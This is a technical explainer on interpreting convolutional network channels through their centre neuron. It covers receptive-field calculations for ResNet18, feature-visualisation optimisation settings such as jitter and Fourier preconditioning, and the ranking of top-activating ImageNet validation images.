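# Inspecting a convolutional channel through its centre neuron: feature visualisations and top-activating ImageNet validation images

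## Channels, centre neurons and the two kinds of image

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing each one through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The network learns the rules for these computations by training on labelled photographs. Because engineers do not write the rules themselves, they do not automatically know what each part of the trained network does. One way to find out is to pick a part and look at the images that activate it most strongly.

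Researchers obtain those pictures in two ways. They search a collection of photographs for the ones that give the strongest response, or they start from random noise and change the pixels little by little until the response is strong. The second method produces a synthetic image called a feature visualisation.

The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and they found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, retell that experiment and credit Erhan, Bengio and others with the synthetic version for artificial networks, which dates from 2009 and goes by the name of activation maximisation. It is an optimisation problem:

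x\* = arg max over x of a(θ, x)

Here x is the image, θ is the network's learned weights and a is the response under study. Training adjusts θ, whereas activation maximisation holds θ fixed and adjusts x. The 2009 work put almost no constraint on the image. Later researchers added constraints to keep it readable, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined several of them into the now-standard recipe.

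### From filter to centre neuron

A colour photograph enters the network as a block of numbers, typically 224 rows by 224 columns by three channels, one each for red, green and blue. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes the channel axis as giving access to different views of the same data. A convolutional layer takes in a block of height by width by channels and outputs another. Each channel in these later blocks holds the output of a single filter rather than a colour.

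A filter is a small block of learned weights. In the first layer of ResNet18, the network used as an example below, each filter is 7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 channels deep, for a total of 147 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products to get one output. It then moves the filter by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeats the calculation until the outputs fill a grid, which is called a channel. The layer has 64 filters and therefore 64 channels.

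In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) define a neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network as a single unit that takes inputs from several others and outputs one number. In a convolutional layer, that means one position of one channel, and the number it outputs for a given image is its activation. Other sources use the term more loosely. Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and the web page *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, part of an online browser for another network, gives the same object both a channel number and a "Neuron ID". A source that reports on "a neuron" may therefore mean a whole channel, so it is worth checking which number the researchers optimised.

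Most layers then pass their sums through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The value before this step, called the pre-ReLU activation, carries information that the later value lacks, since two images that score −0.1 and −20 both come out at zero.

A channel in the middle of ResNet18 may have 14 by 14 positions, so one photograph produces 196 activations in that channel. Researchers often keep only the activation of the centre neuron, the one at the middle of the grid. This is justified because every neuron in the channel applies the same filter weights, so a pattern that excites one neuron should excite another equally when it moves to the corresponding place in the image. This property is called translation equivariance. If it held exactly, the picture that most excites the centre neuron would be, apart from a shift, the picture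 that most excites any neuron in the channel.

The neurons in a channel are not exactly interchangeable, mainly because of the edges. To apply a filter at the border of an image, the network has to pad the image with extra values, usually zeros, and these values form a pattern. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, identified filters that respond to the padding in most, if not all, convolutional models trained with a fixed padding rule. A neuron in the corner of the grid therefore represents its channel poorly. The centre neuron is farthest from the border, so padding affects it least.

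Most of the grids in ResNet18 are even-sized and have no exact middle, so the choice of centre neuron depends on the code. Lucent, a PyTorch adaptation of Lucid, the code released with *Feature Visualization*, uses the centre position by default in its neuron objective. On an even grid, it picks the bottom-right neuron of the middle four, which is row 7, column 7 of a 14 by 14 grid, counting from zero. The file *spatial.py*, from a separate project that maps receptive fields, computes the centre as (size − 1)//2, which gives the top-left neuron of the four. The two choices are one row and one column apart, and the size of the resulting shift in the image depends on the spacing between the neurons' windows.

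### How much of the image reaches the centre neuron

The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the input image that can affect its activation. Anything outside it makes no difference at all. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a chain of layers, where layer l has a filter kₗ pixels wide and a stride of sₗ:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

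Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. This product of strides is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Operations that treat each position separately, such as ReLU, count as filters of width one, so they don't widen the field.

ResNet18's receptive field can be calculated by hand. The first layer is a convolution of width 7 and stride 2, so the field starts at 7 pixels. The next layer is a pooling layer with stride 2, which keeps only the largest number in each 3 by 3 patch. It adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11, and neighbouring positions in its output are 4 input pixels apart. The rest of the network's convolutions are in four stages of two blocks each, labelled 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 and so on to 4.1. Each block contains two convolutions of width 3.

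The four convolutions of stage one add 2 × 4 = 8 pixels each, which gives 11 + 32 = 43 at the output of block 1.1. The first convolution of stage two also adds 8, because its input still has the old spacing of 4 pixels. Its stride of 2 doubles the spacing to 8 pixels, so the other three add 16 each, which gives 43 + 8 + 48 = 99. The increments double again in stage three, giving 99 + 16 + 96 = 211, and in stage four, giving 211 + 32 + 192 = 435.

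ResNet18 also has shortcuts around its blocks, so there are many paths from the image to any given neuron. These paths all centre on the same spot, so the longest one determines the receptive field, and the receptive field figures are still correct.

| Output of block | Grid | Channels | Spacing of neurons (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels wide) | Centre neuron's field is centred on pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
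| 1.1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 4 | 43 | 112 |
| 2.1 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 8 | 99 | 112 |
| 3.1 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 16 | 211 | 112 |
| 4.1 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 32 | 435 | 96 |

The last column uses the same paper's formula for the middle of the field, with Lucent's choice of position and pixels numbered from 0 to 223. In the first three stages, the centre neuron sits within a pixel of the middle of the image. The 7 by 7 grid is the only one with an exact middle, but its centre neuron sits about 15 pixels up and to the left of the image's middle, because each halving of the grid keeps the first position and drops the last.

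In block 1.1 the centre neuron's window covers less than 4% of the image's area, so a pattern in one corner of a photograph doesn't affect that neuron, however strongly it activates others in the same channel. In block 3.1 the window covers nearly nine tenths of the image, running from pixel 7 to pixel 217 in each direction. Of the 196 positions, only the one Lucent uses has a window that fits entirely inside the image. Under the other convention, the window would start in the padding, nine pixels outside the image.

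The restriction no longer applies by stage four. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) describes the receptive fields in blocks 4.0 and 4.1 as close to the size of the image. The formula gives 307 and 435 pixels, both well over the image size.

These are theoretical receptive fields, though. They include every pixel that can influence the output at all, and some pixels have much more influence than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this influence by the partial derivative of the central output with respect to each input pixel, which describes how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this derivative is not negligible.

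Their simplest case shows why the effective receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one. It has four layers along one dimension, each with a filter two pixels wide and all weights equal to one. The top neuron depends on five input pixels, which reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively, so the middle pixel counts six times as much as either end. With more layers, these numbers approach a Gaussian (bell) curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly, so the effective share of the field shrinks as the network deepens. For sixteen layers of width 3 with equal weights, the theoretical field is 33 pixels and one standard deviation of the curve is about 3.3 pixels.

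Luo and colleagues also tested the prediction on artificial networks. On logarithmic scales, the effective size grew with depth at a slope of 0.56 (theory predicts 0.5), and the ratio of effective to theoretical size fell at a slope of −0.43 (theory predicts −0.5). The proof relies on assumptions that real networks break, such as weights that are independent of the activations. ResNet-style shortcuts also make the effective field smaller, strides above one make it larger, and in some networks it grows during training. The result therefore describes the shape of the effective field in a trained ResNet18 but doesn't give its size in pixels. Although the theoretical field of block 4.1 is 435 pixels wide, content near the middle of the photograph very probably affects the centre neuron more than content near the edges.

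### The photographs, the two networks and the display

The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Most image-recognition research uses a version with 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchenware. Its validation set holds 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class, which researchers keep out of training to measure accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Here the set serves as a fixed, shared collection of natural images. A researcher runs all 50,000 through the network, records the centre neuron's activation for each and keeps the images with the highest activations.

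Two networks from the mid-2010s, both trained on ImageNet, come up repeatedly. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side within a layer such as mixed4a and stacks their outputs as channels of one block. Olah and colleagues developed their feature visualisation method on it, and researchers have catalogued more features in it than in any other vision network.

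ResNet18, the smallest member of the ResNet family, is distinguished by its shortcuts, which carry each block's input past the block's two convolutions. The network adds this input to the convolutions' output, element by element, and then applies a ReLU. Where a stage begins by halving the grid and doubling the number of channels, the shortcut has its own convolution to make the sizes match. The running sum that passes from block to block is called the residual stream, and InceptionV1 has no equivalent. Researchers can therefore inspect the same channel number at three points in a block: at the input that takes the shortcut, at the output of the convolutions before the sum, and after the sum.

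*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) shows each channel in one display, with a column for each of these points. The top row has the synthetic image for the centre neuron, the middle row has the synthetic image for the entire channel, and the bottom row has the nine ImageNet validation photographs that activate the centre neuron most strongly. The display for channel 80 in block 3.1, for instance, shows a spotted texture, with smaller spots in the input column than in the pre-sum column.

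The top and bottom rows both show images that strongly activate the centre neuron, the top row by optimising pixels freely and the bottom row by selecting from 50,000 photographs. The middle row shows images optimised to raise the channel's average activation over all positions of the grid. Olah and colleagues write the neuron objective as layer[x, y, z], where x and y are the position and z is the channel, and the channel objective as layer[:, :, z], where the colons stand for every position. According to Lucent's *Native Objectives* page, every position responds to the same pattern, so the channel objective is raised by repeating that pattern across the picture, whereas the neuron objective should produce a single instance of it within the neuron's receptive field.

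Longon's 2024 paper uses the same three rows. It includes the channel image only for viewing and uses the centre-neuron version for all measurements on synthetic images. The better-known images of InceptionV1 are mostly channel images, since Olah and colleagues made most of theirs with the channel objective. Such an image will probably show a repeating pattern, while a centre-neuron image from ResNet18 will probably show a single object or patch, even where the two channels respond to much the same thing.

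Showing the top nine photographs is a convention, which Nguyen and colleagues already called common practice in 2019. They warned that such a set may show only one of several types of feature that a unit responds to. The InceptionV1 browser mentioned above shows ten photographs, each beside a crop of the region most responsible for the activation.

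## How the synthetic image of a centre neuron is made

Activation maximisation looks for the image that maximises some response a(θ, x). For a centre neuron that response is one number inside the network, and researchers usually maximise its average over small random changes to the image:

x\* = arg max over x of E[ A(l, c, i₀, j₀; τ(x)) ]

A(l, c, i, j; x) is the activation that image x produces in layer l, channel c, at row i and column j of the grid, and (i₀, j₀) is the middle position. Here τ is a random transformation, such as a slight shift or rotation, and E is the average over the transformations the researcher allows. The notation no longer includes the weights θ because they never change. Pixel values must stay within the range a screen can display, because otherwise the activation could often grow without limit as the contrast increased.

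Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a trained network, so researchers approximate the answer by gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Apply one randomly drawn transformation to it.
3. Run the result through the network as far as layer l and read off the centre neuron's activation.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
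5. Change the image by a small step in the direction of the gradient.
6. Go back to step 2 with a new transformation, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Using one transformation per round gives only a rough estimate of the average in the formula, but the errors largely cancel over hundreds or thousands of rounds.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Without the transformations or any other constraint, the procedure easily raises the activation but produces an image that people can't interpret. *Feature Visualization* describes the typical result as full of noise and high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next. After many steps, some of what the neuron detects in photographs tends to appear too, but the noise dominates. Olah and colleagues linked these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to change a network's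 output drastically.

The 2017 article "Feature Visualization" says that the cause of these high-frequency patterns is not fully understood, but that an important part of it is the checkerboard that strided convolutions and pooling layers imprint on the gradient. In the first layer of ResNet18, for example, the filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so pixels along each axis alternate between lying under three filter positions and four. In two dimensions the count is 9, 12 or 16. Even if every filter position passed back an equal gradient, some pixels would receive nearly twice as much as their diagonal neighbours. The max pooling layer that follows makes the gradient more uneven, because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each patch. Each step of gradient ascent adds a little more of this grid to the image.

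Early methods reduced high frequencies directly, either by subtracting a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or by blurring the image a little at every step. Lucent still offers blurring as an objective equivalent to replacing the image with (1 − k) × image + k × blurred image. Both methods also weaken edges, which are made of high frequencies and which many neurons respond to. The 2017 recipe instead stores the image in a different form and requires the activation to stay high under small transformations of the image.

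### The 2017 recipe

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and a Fourier transform finds the strength of each wave. Gradient ascent adjusts these strengths, and the program converts them to pixels before each pass through the network. Photographs have far more energy in low-frequency waves than in high-frequency ones. The recipe therefore scales the stored strengths so that a typical photograph would have equal energy at every frequency. This scaling makes the high-frequency waves grow slowly.

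Suppose a wave's strength in the image is s × z, where z is the stored number and s is its scale. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is s times the gradient for the wave's strength. Converting the change in z back into the image multiplies it by s again, so a plain gradient step changes the wave's strength in proportion to s². For the same gradient, a fine wave with a tenth of the scale of a broad one changes a hundredth as much. The recipe uses Adam, an optimiser that roughly equalises the step sizes of all the stored numbers, which brings the ratio closer to a tenth.

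Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs mostly rise and fall together, and an optimiser that treats them as independent easily produces garish colours. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance of the three colour values in the training set and factored the matrix as LLᵀ (a Cholesky decomposition). The optimiser works on three uncorrelated numbers per pixel, and the program multiplies them by L to get red, green and blue.

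Mathematicians call this kind of change of variables preconditioning. It doesn't rule out any image, so the maxima of the activation stay where they were, but it changes the path of gradient ascent and may change which maximum it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggested that it was very slowly approaching a similar result. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

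A tutorial notebook for Lucid 0.2.3 illustrates the difference in speed on just one channel, channel 2 of InceptionV1's mixed4a layer. It does one 512-step run with ordinary pixels and one with the Fourier and colour changes. The score was 809 with ordinary pixels and 1,191 with the changes, which is 47% higher.

The rest of the recipe is a series of transformations, which *Feature Visualization* applies in this order at every step:

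1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Jitter suppresses noise because a shift affects fine patterns much more than broad ones. If a pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel, a one-pixel shift swaps the two, so a pattern that raised the activation before the shift may well lower it afterwards. Averaged over many shifts, such a pattern adds little to the activation. A wave 64 pixels long hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so it still contributes. Shifts also move the image relative to the checkerboard in the gradient, so the extra gradient falls on different pixels each time. Rotation and scaling work similarly,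 but have the most effect far from the middle of the image.

Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 in their 2017 paper. Lucent runs 512 steps by default, a fifth as many, so a researcher who cites that paper but keeps the default has not used exactly the same procedure.

Transforming the image during optimisation protects it against noise but lowers its activation score. The same Lucid notebook optimised channel 476 of mixed4a for 512 steps under several settings. It printed a score of 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with a jitter of 2 pixels and 1,196 with a heavy mixture of padding, jitter, scaling and rotation. Some of the drop may come from scoring the transformed image instead of the finished one. Either way, the run with the least protection against noise scored highest, so a high activation is poor evidence that an image is good. The activations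 of two synthetic images are comparable only if the researcher used the same transformations for both.

### One neuron or the whole channel

For a grid of H rows and W columns, the two objectives are:

neuron objective = A(l, c, i₀, j₀; x)

channel objective = (1 / HW) × Σ A(l, c, i, j; x), summed over all rows i and columns j

The channel objective averages over 196 neurons in block 3.1 of ResNet18 and 3,136 in block 1.1. Its gradient is the average of those neurons' gradients. Each neuron's gradient is confined to its own receptive field, but together the fields cover the image. The neuron objective has a gradient only inside the centre neuron's receptive field, so in block 1.1, before any jitter, nearly all of the image has no direct effect on the score.

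Something still appears outside the neuron's receptive field. If the optimiser adjusts pixels, the starting noise stays there. If it adjusts waves, which each span the whole image, changes that raise the neuron's activation leave traces outside the field. Jitter and rotation also widen the region that affects the neuron, because they bring different pixels into its field at different steps. The safest way to read a centre-neuron image from an early block is to mark the receptive field and ignore what lies outside it.

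The channel objective is better for viewing early layers. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that neurons in InceptionV1's layer 3a have small receptive fields, so the layer's channel images show the small patterns they respond to, tiled across the frame. This tiling is easier to recognise than one small patch surrounded by irrelevant pixels. By layer 4c, where the appendix lists channels for palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes, the patterns are complex enough that the neuron objective often helps.

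The overlap between receptive fields probably explains the change. Neighbouring neurons in block 3.1 of ResNet18 are 16 pixels apart and have receptive fields 211 pixels wide, so these fields share 92% of their width. A 224-pixel image has no room for 196 separate objects of that size. Optimising the whole channel therefore tends to produce many partial or merged copies of an object, while optimising a single neuron can use all the space for one copy.

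The neuron objective has an advantage for measurement at any depth. If a researcher ranks photographs by the centre neuron's activation, a synthetic image optimised for the same neuron can be compared with them directly. An image optimised for the whole channel does not guarantee this, because it can contain several copies of a pattern, and the centre neuron can fall between two of them.

Using one neuron per channel also keeps the number of images manageable. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* notes that networks often contain millions of neurons, too many to visualise one by one, and recommends visualising channels instead. The output of block 3.1 has 50,176 neurons but only 256 channels, so visualising the centre neuron of each channel requires only 256 images.

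### Jitter and the centre neuron

Jitter is a mild constraint under the channel objective. When the image shifts, the pattern moves from one neuron towards another that applies the same filter, so the average over the grid changes little. Under the neuron objective, the target neuron is fixed, so the same shift can move the pattern away from it.

Suppose a neuron responds to a single spot and tolerates a displacement of up to 4 pixels along each axis. If the jitter can move the image by any whole number of pixels from −16 to 16, only 9 of the 33 possible shifts along each axis keep the spot in range. Over both axes, that is 81 of 1,089 shifts, or about 7%. An image with one perfect spot in the middle would therefore score nothing at most steps. An image with spots scattered over the area would score more often, even if each additional spot slightly weakened the neuron's response to the one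 in the middle. Gradient ascent moves towards the image with scattered spots, so the centre neuron may respond only moderately when the researcher shows that image to the network unshifted.

Longon encountered this problem with ResNet18 in 2024, when high jitter did not reliably produce a high activation in the centre neuron after optimisation. Longon therefore set the jitter by depth, with the second jitter always half the first, and kept the same settings in 2025. The table lists these settings beside the receptive fields, calculated as in the previous section.

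| Output of block | Receptive field (pixels wide) | 16 pixels as a share of the field | 16 pixels in grid positions | Longon's first jitter (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 43 | 37% | 4 | none |
| 2.0 | 67 | 24% | 2 | none |
| 2.1 | 99 | 16% | 2 | 4 (pre-sum output) |
| 3.0 | 147 | 11% | 1 | 4 |
| 3.1 | 211 | 8% | 1 | 16 |
| 4.0 | 307 | 5% | ½ | 16 |
| 4.1 | 435 | 4% | ½ | 16 |

In block 1.1, the standard jitter can move a pattern by more than a third of the receptive field, far enough to excite a neuron four grid positions away. In block 3.1, the same shift is 8% of the field and one grid position. The jitter in the last column never exceeds 8% of the field. These shares are calculated from the theoretical receptive field. The effective field is smaller, so the jitter covers a larger share of it.

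Longon reports the problem from a practitioner's experience, without giving a failure rate or comparing activations with and without jitter. The account therefore establishes that the problem exists, but not how large it is at each depth. Longon also notes that less jitter makes the images less readable. The early-block images lack one of the main protections against noise, so their rougher appearance can't be assumed to be a property of early channels.

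Longon describes using 4 pixels of jitter for the pre-sum output of block 2.1 and the default of 16 for "the remainder of the blocks", so it is unclear how much was used for the input and post-sum outputs of that block. If the columns in one display had different jitter, some of the visible difference between them could come from the optimisation.

"Jitter 16" can also mean different things in different programs. According to Lucent's documentation, jitter d shifts the image by up to d pixels in either direction. The 16-pixel and 8-pixel jitters together could then move the image by up to 24 pixels, more than half the width of the field in block 1.1. But Lucent was developed further after its first version, so the documentation may not match the version Longon used. If that version treated 16 as the full width of the range, the 16-pixel jitter would shift the image by at most 8 pixels, or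 19% of the field in block 1.1. Anyone repeating the work would need to check the transform in the version they install.

### Starting below zero

Gradient ascent can also fail at the first step. Many neurons have a negative pre-ReLU activation on random noise, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slight change to the image leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and the image never changes.

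The remedy is to optimise the pre-ReLU activation. If it starts at −20, the optimiser can still use the gradient to raise it to −19, and continue until it is positive. Above zero, the pre- and post-ReLU activations are equal, so an image that maximises one also maximises the other, as long as the maximum is positive.

In Lucid this means choosing a layer whose name ends in "pre_relu", as the tutorial does. ResNet18 takes more work because its standard code applies the ReLU directly to the sum at the end of each block, with no convenient point to read the sum first. Longon inserted identity layers, which pass their input on unchanged, after the sum so that the software could read it there. The pre-sum output needs no such change because no ReLU is applied to it before the addition.

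Max pooling causes a similar problem. If every value in a patch is zero after a ReLU, no gradient reaches the image. The input to ResNet18's first residual block, 1.0, comes straight from a max pooling layer. Longon left this block out of the study because frequent zero gradients made synthetic images difficult to obtain there. Its absence from the results is therefore not evidence about its channels.

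### Different starts, different images

The activation has many local maxima, which are images that no small change can improve. The image that gradient ascent produces depends on the initial noise and the randomly drawn transformations. A restart, which is a second run with different random numbers, gives another image that may differ in small details or show another facet of the same channel. Olah and colleagues also devised a diversity term, with which several images are optimised together and made to differ. Longon warns that the number of channels meeting the 2025 paper's criteria may vary because of this randomness.

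In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found that the restart with the highest activation does not always give the most readable image. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts how strongly each part of the brain's surface will respond when a person in a scanner watches a video. Bladon and Bent optimised still images for seven brain regions, with five restarts of 3,000 steps for each. For a region known to respond to faces, all five images contained facial features. Readability varied more than activation did, and the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

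This is thin evidence for convolutional channels, because it comes from five restarts, judged by eye, for one region of a different kind of model. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five images in their figure with the clearest face their method had produced. In a more controlled comparison, they optimised for the face region once in greyscale and once in colour, keeping the other settings the same. The predicted activations were nearly equal, at 0.339 and 0.343, but only the colour image had a layer of high-frequency texture over the face. Activation also failed to separate readable content from noise in the Lucid scores.

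Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by inspection. That gives readable pictures, but the researcher's expectations can influence the choice, because someone who believes a channel detects faces will tend to pick the restart that looks most like a face. Showing every restart with its activation avoids the choice, and five small images take up little space.

### Settings that a report must state

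A synthetic image depends on both the network and the procedure used to make it, so readers can attribute what they see to the network only if they know the procedure. The procedure varies between recent papers. *VITAL* (Gorgun, 2025) still applies jitter at every step but uses Adam at a learning rate of 1.0, twenty times the 2017 value, and reports results for three random seeds (the numbers that initialise a program's random choices). The table lists what another researcher would need to reproduce an image, with examples specific enough to copy.

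| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Network and weights | ResNet18 from the torchvision library, weights IMAGENET1K_V1 (Longon) |
| Layer | Sum at the end of block 3.1, before the ReLU |
| Channel and position | Channel 80, row 7, column 7, all counted from zero |
| Form of the image | Fourier coefficients on a 64 × 64 grid, enlarged to a 256 × 256 image, greyscale (Bladon and Bent) |
| Transformations | The six steps of the 2017 recipe, in order, with the range of each and the values that fill the padding |
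| Optimiser | Adam, 2,560 steps, learning rate 0.05 (*Feature Visualization*) |
| Restarts | Five, with seeds 42, 1042, 2042, 3042 and 4042 (Bladon and Bent) |
| Choice of image | All restarts shown, or the rule for picking one |

The software's name and version also belong in the list, since they determine the default number of steps, which neuron is treated as the middle of an even grid, and what a jitter value means. Even with a complete list, it may not be possible to reproduce an image pixel for pixel. Bladon and Bent found that runs with identical seeds diverged because their graphics card's low-precision arithmetic was not fully repeatable.

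A report should also give the centre neuron's activation on the finished image, measured without any transformation. Readers can use this number to detect the failure that Longon described, and can compare it with the neuron's activations on the photographs.

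## How the top-activating validation images are chosen

The photographs in a display like Longon's come from a ranking of the whole ImageNet validation set. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, describe such a ranking for InceptionV1 in enough detail to repeat it. With the centre neuron's activation as the score, the procedure is:

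1. Resize each of the 50,000 photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 by 224.
2. Normalise the colours by subtracting the dataset's average red, green and blue values and dividing by their standard deviations.
3. Run the result through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the centre neuron's activation.
4. Sort the photographs by this number and keep the top nine.

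Nine photographs are 0.018% of the validation set, so the display leaves out nearly all of the neuron's range, including the middle. Each run through the network produces the activations of every channel, so ranking the photographs for all 256 channels of block 3.1 takes no more runs than ranking them for one.

The first step, preprocessing, affects what the network receives. Borowski and colleagues squash every photograph into a square. The standard method, as *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes it, shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels, keeps the proportions and then takes the central crop. For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, squashing keeps 77% of the picture but makes everything in it a quarter narrower, while the standard method preserves the shapes but keeps only 57% of the picture. Either way, the network never receives content at the edges.

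### Three ways to score a photograph

The channel produces a grid of activations for each photograph, so sorting the photographs requires reducing each grid to a single number. Longon uses the centre neuron's activation, while Borowski and colleagues use the mean over the grid. A third option is the maximum over the grid. In *Tinkering Under the Hood*, Krishnan and Ramanan (2016) do something similar by collecting the image patches that activate a neuron most, wherever they lie in the photograph.

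An invented example with 3 by 3 grids shows how much the choice matters.

| Photograph | Activations | Mean | Maximum | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 everywhere | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 in one corner, 0 elsewhere | 1 | **9** | 0 |
| C | 5 at the centre, 0 elsewhere | 0.56 | 5 | **5** |

Each photograph comes first under one rule and last under another.

Ranking images by mean activation favours patterns that cover the picture, such as fur, gravel or brickwork. It can miss an image of a single small object even if the channel responds strongly to that object. In a 14 by 14 grid, one activation of 9 with zeros elsewhere gives a mean of 0.046, which is lower than the mean of a grid with 0.05 at every position.

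Ranking by the maximum uses the strongest response at any position in a photograph and ignores how much of the picture the pattern covers. It is also the rule most affected by odd activations at the border, because one unusual position out of 196 is enough to put a photograph at the top of the ranking.

The centre rule ignores everything outside one neuron's window. It ranks photograph B last, although B contains the strongest response of the three.

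The mean also depends on whether the researcher reads the activations before or after the ReLU. Borowski and colleagues read them before the ReLU. If the eight zeros in photograph B were −2 before the ReLU, its mean there would be −0.78, which puts it below C. After the ReLU, its mean is 1, which puts it in second place. The other two rules each use a single activation per photograph, so the ReLU doesn't change the order of their top photographs as long as the scores are positive.

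The rule for scoring photographs should match the objective used for the synthetic image. Borowski and colleagues optimise the channel's average activation and rank photographs by the same average. Longon's measurements use the centre neuron for both. If a researcher uses the average for one and the centre neuron for the other, a difference between the synthetic image and the photographs may come from that mismatch.

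### What the centre rule gains and what it misses

The centre rule makes the photographs comparable with the synthetic image, and it also keeps the relevant region the same in every photograph. In block 2.1 of ResNet18, this region runs from pixel 63 to pixel 161 in both directions. Under the maximum rule, the researcher has to find the position with the highest activation in each photograph and work out which region affects it, and under the mean rule there is no single region to look at.

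The drawback is that an object away from the middle of the image may not affect the choice at all. How often this happens depends on where people place the subject in a photograph, and they tend to place it in the middle.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured how centred objects are in the ImageNet validation set, using annotators' boxes around the objects. Each object's score is 1 minus the distance between the middle of its box and the middle of the image, measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Most classes scored high, and few objects were in the corners. The average object filled about half the image. Toyshops were the highest-scoring class and volleyballs the lowest, so the centre rule is more likely to miss a volleyball than a toyshop.

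*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports similar figures for the 42% of ImageNet's training photographs that have boxes. More than 30% of the boxes were centred in the middle 0.82% of the image's area. In a 224-pixel square, that is a patch about 20 pixels wide, less than half the width of the centre neuron's window in block 1.1. The object's box contained the image's centre 83.9% of the time.

The centre rule therefore misses fewer objects than it would in a random collection of photographs. If the validation set resembles the training set, the centre of the image lies outside the object's bounding box in about 8,000 of the 50,000 photographs. That still leaves plenty to supply the nine top-activating images for a channel that responds to grass or sky.

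Centring also affects which part of an object the neuron receives. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the dog's face. A neuron with a small window in the middle of such a photograph will mostly receive fur or nose, and seldom the dog's outline or feet. The top photographs for an early channel may therefore overrepresent areas inside an object's outline.

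Changing the dataset does not necessarily remove the centre bias. *ImageNet-Hard* finds a strong centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two test sets designed to be difficult for networks trained on ImageNet. Enlarging each image and cropping its middle made nearly all the tested models more accurate on both. COCO, whose photographs usually contain several objects, is less centred. *Neglected Free Lunch* reports that fewer than 4% of COCO's objects are at the centre, compared with more than 30% for ImageNet, so the centre rule would miss far more objects in COCO.

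The centre rule can be checked by ranking the photographs again by the channel's highest activation at any position. If the two sets of nine show the same kind of content, the centre rule has probably missed little. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) instead takes one random position from each of a million training photographs, excluding the edges "due to boundary effects".

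### Padding and stride

The centre neuron represents its channel imperfectly, partly because of zero padding.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tests the effect of padding with a small network trained to read off positions in an image. The network did better with one pixel of zero padding than with none, and better still with two. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains how position information can survive averaging each channel over its whole grid, because it is encoded in the channels themselves. If a channel carries such information, its centre neuron can't show how the response varies with position.

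In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector to see padding effects directly. Because the image was blank, any variation across a grid had to come from the network. The second layer's average grid was uniform except for a border one position wide. The border effects grew thicker in later layers and had begun to spread inwards by the eighth. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when it lay in an affected band, but a high score when the researchers shifted the scene up or down.

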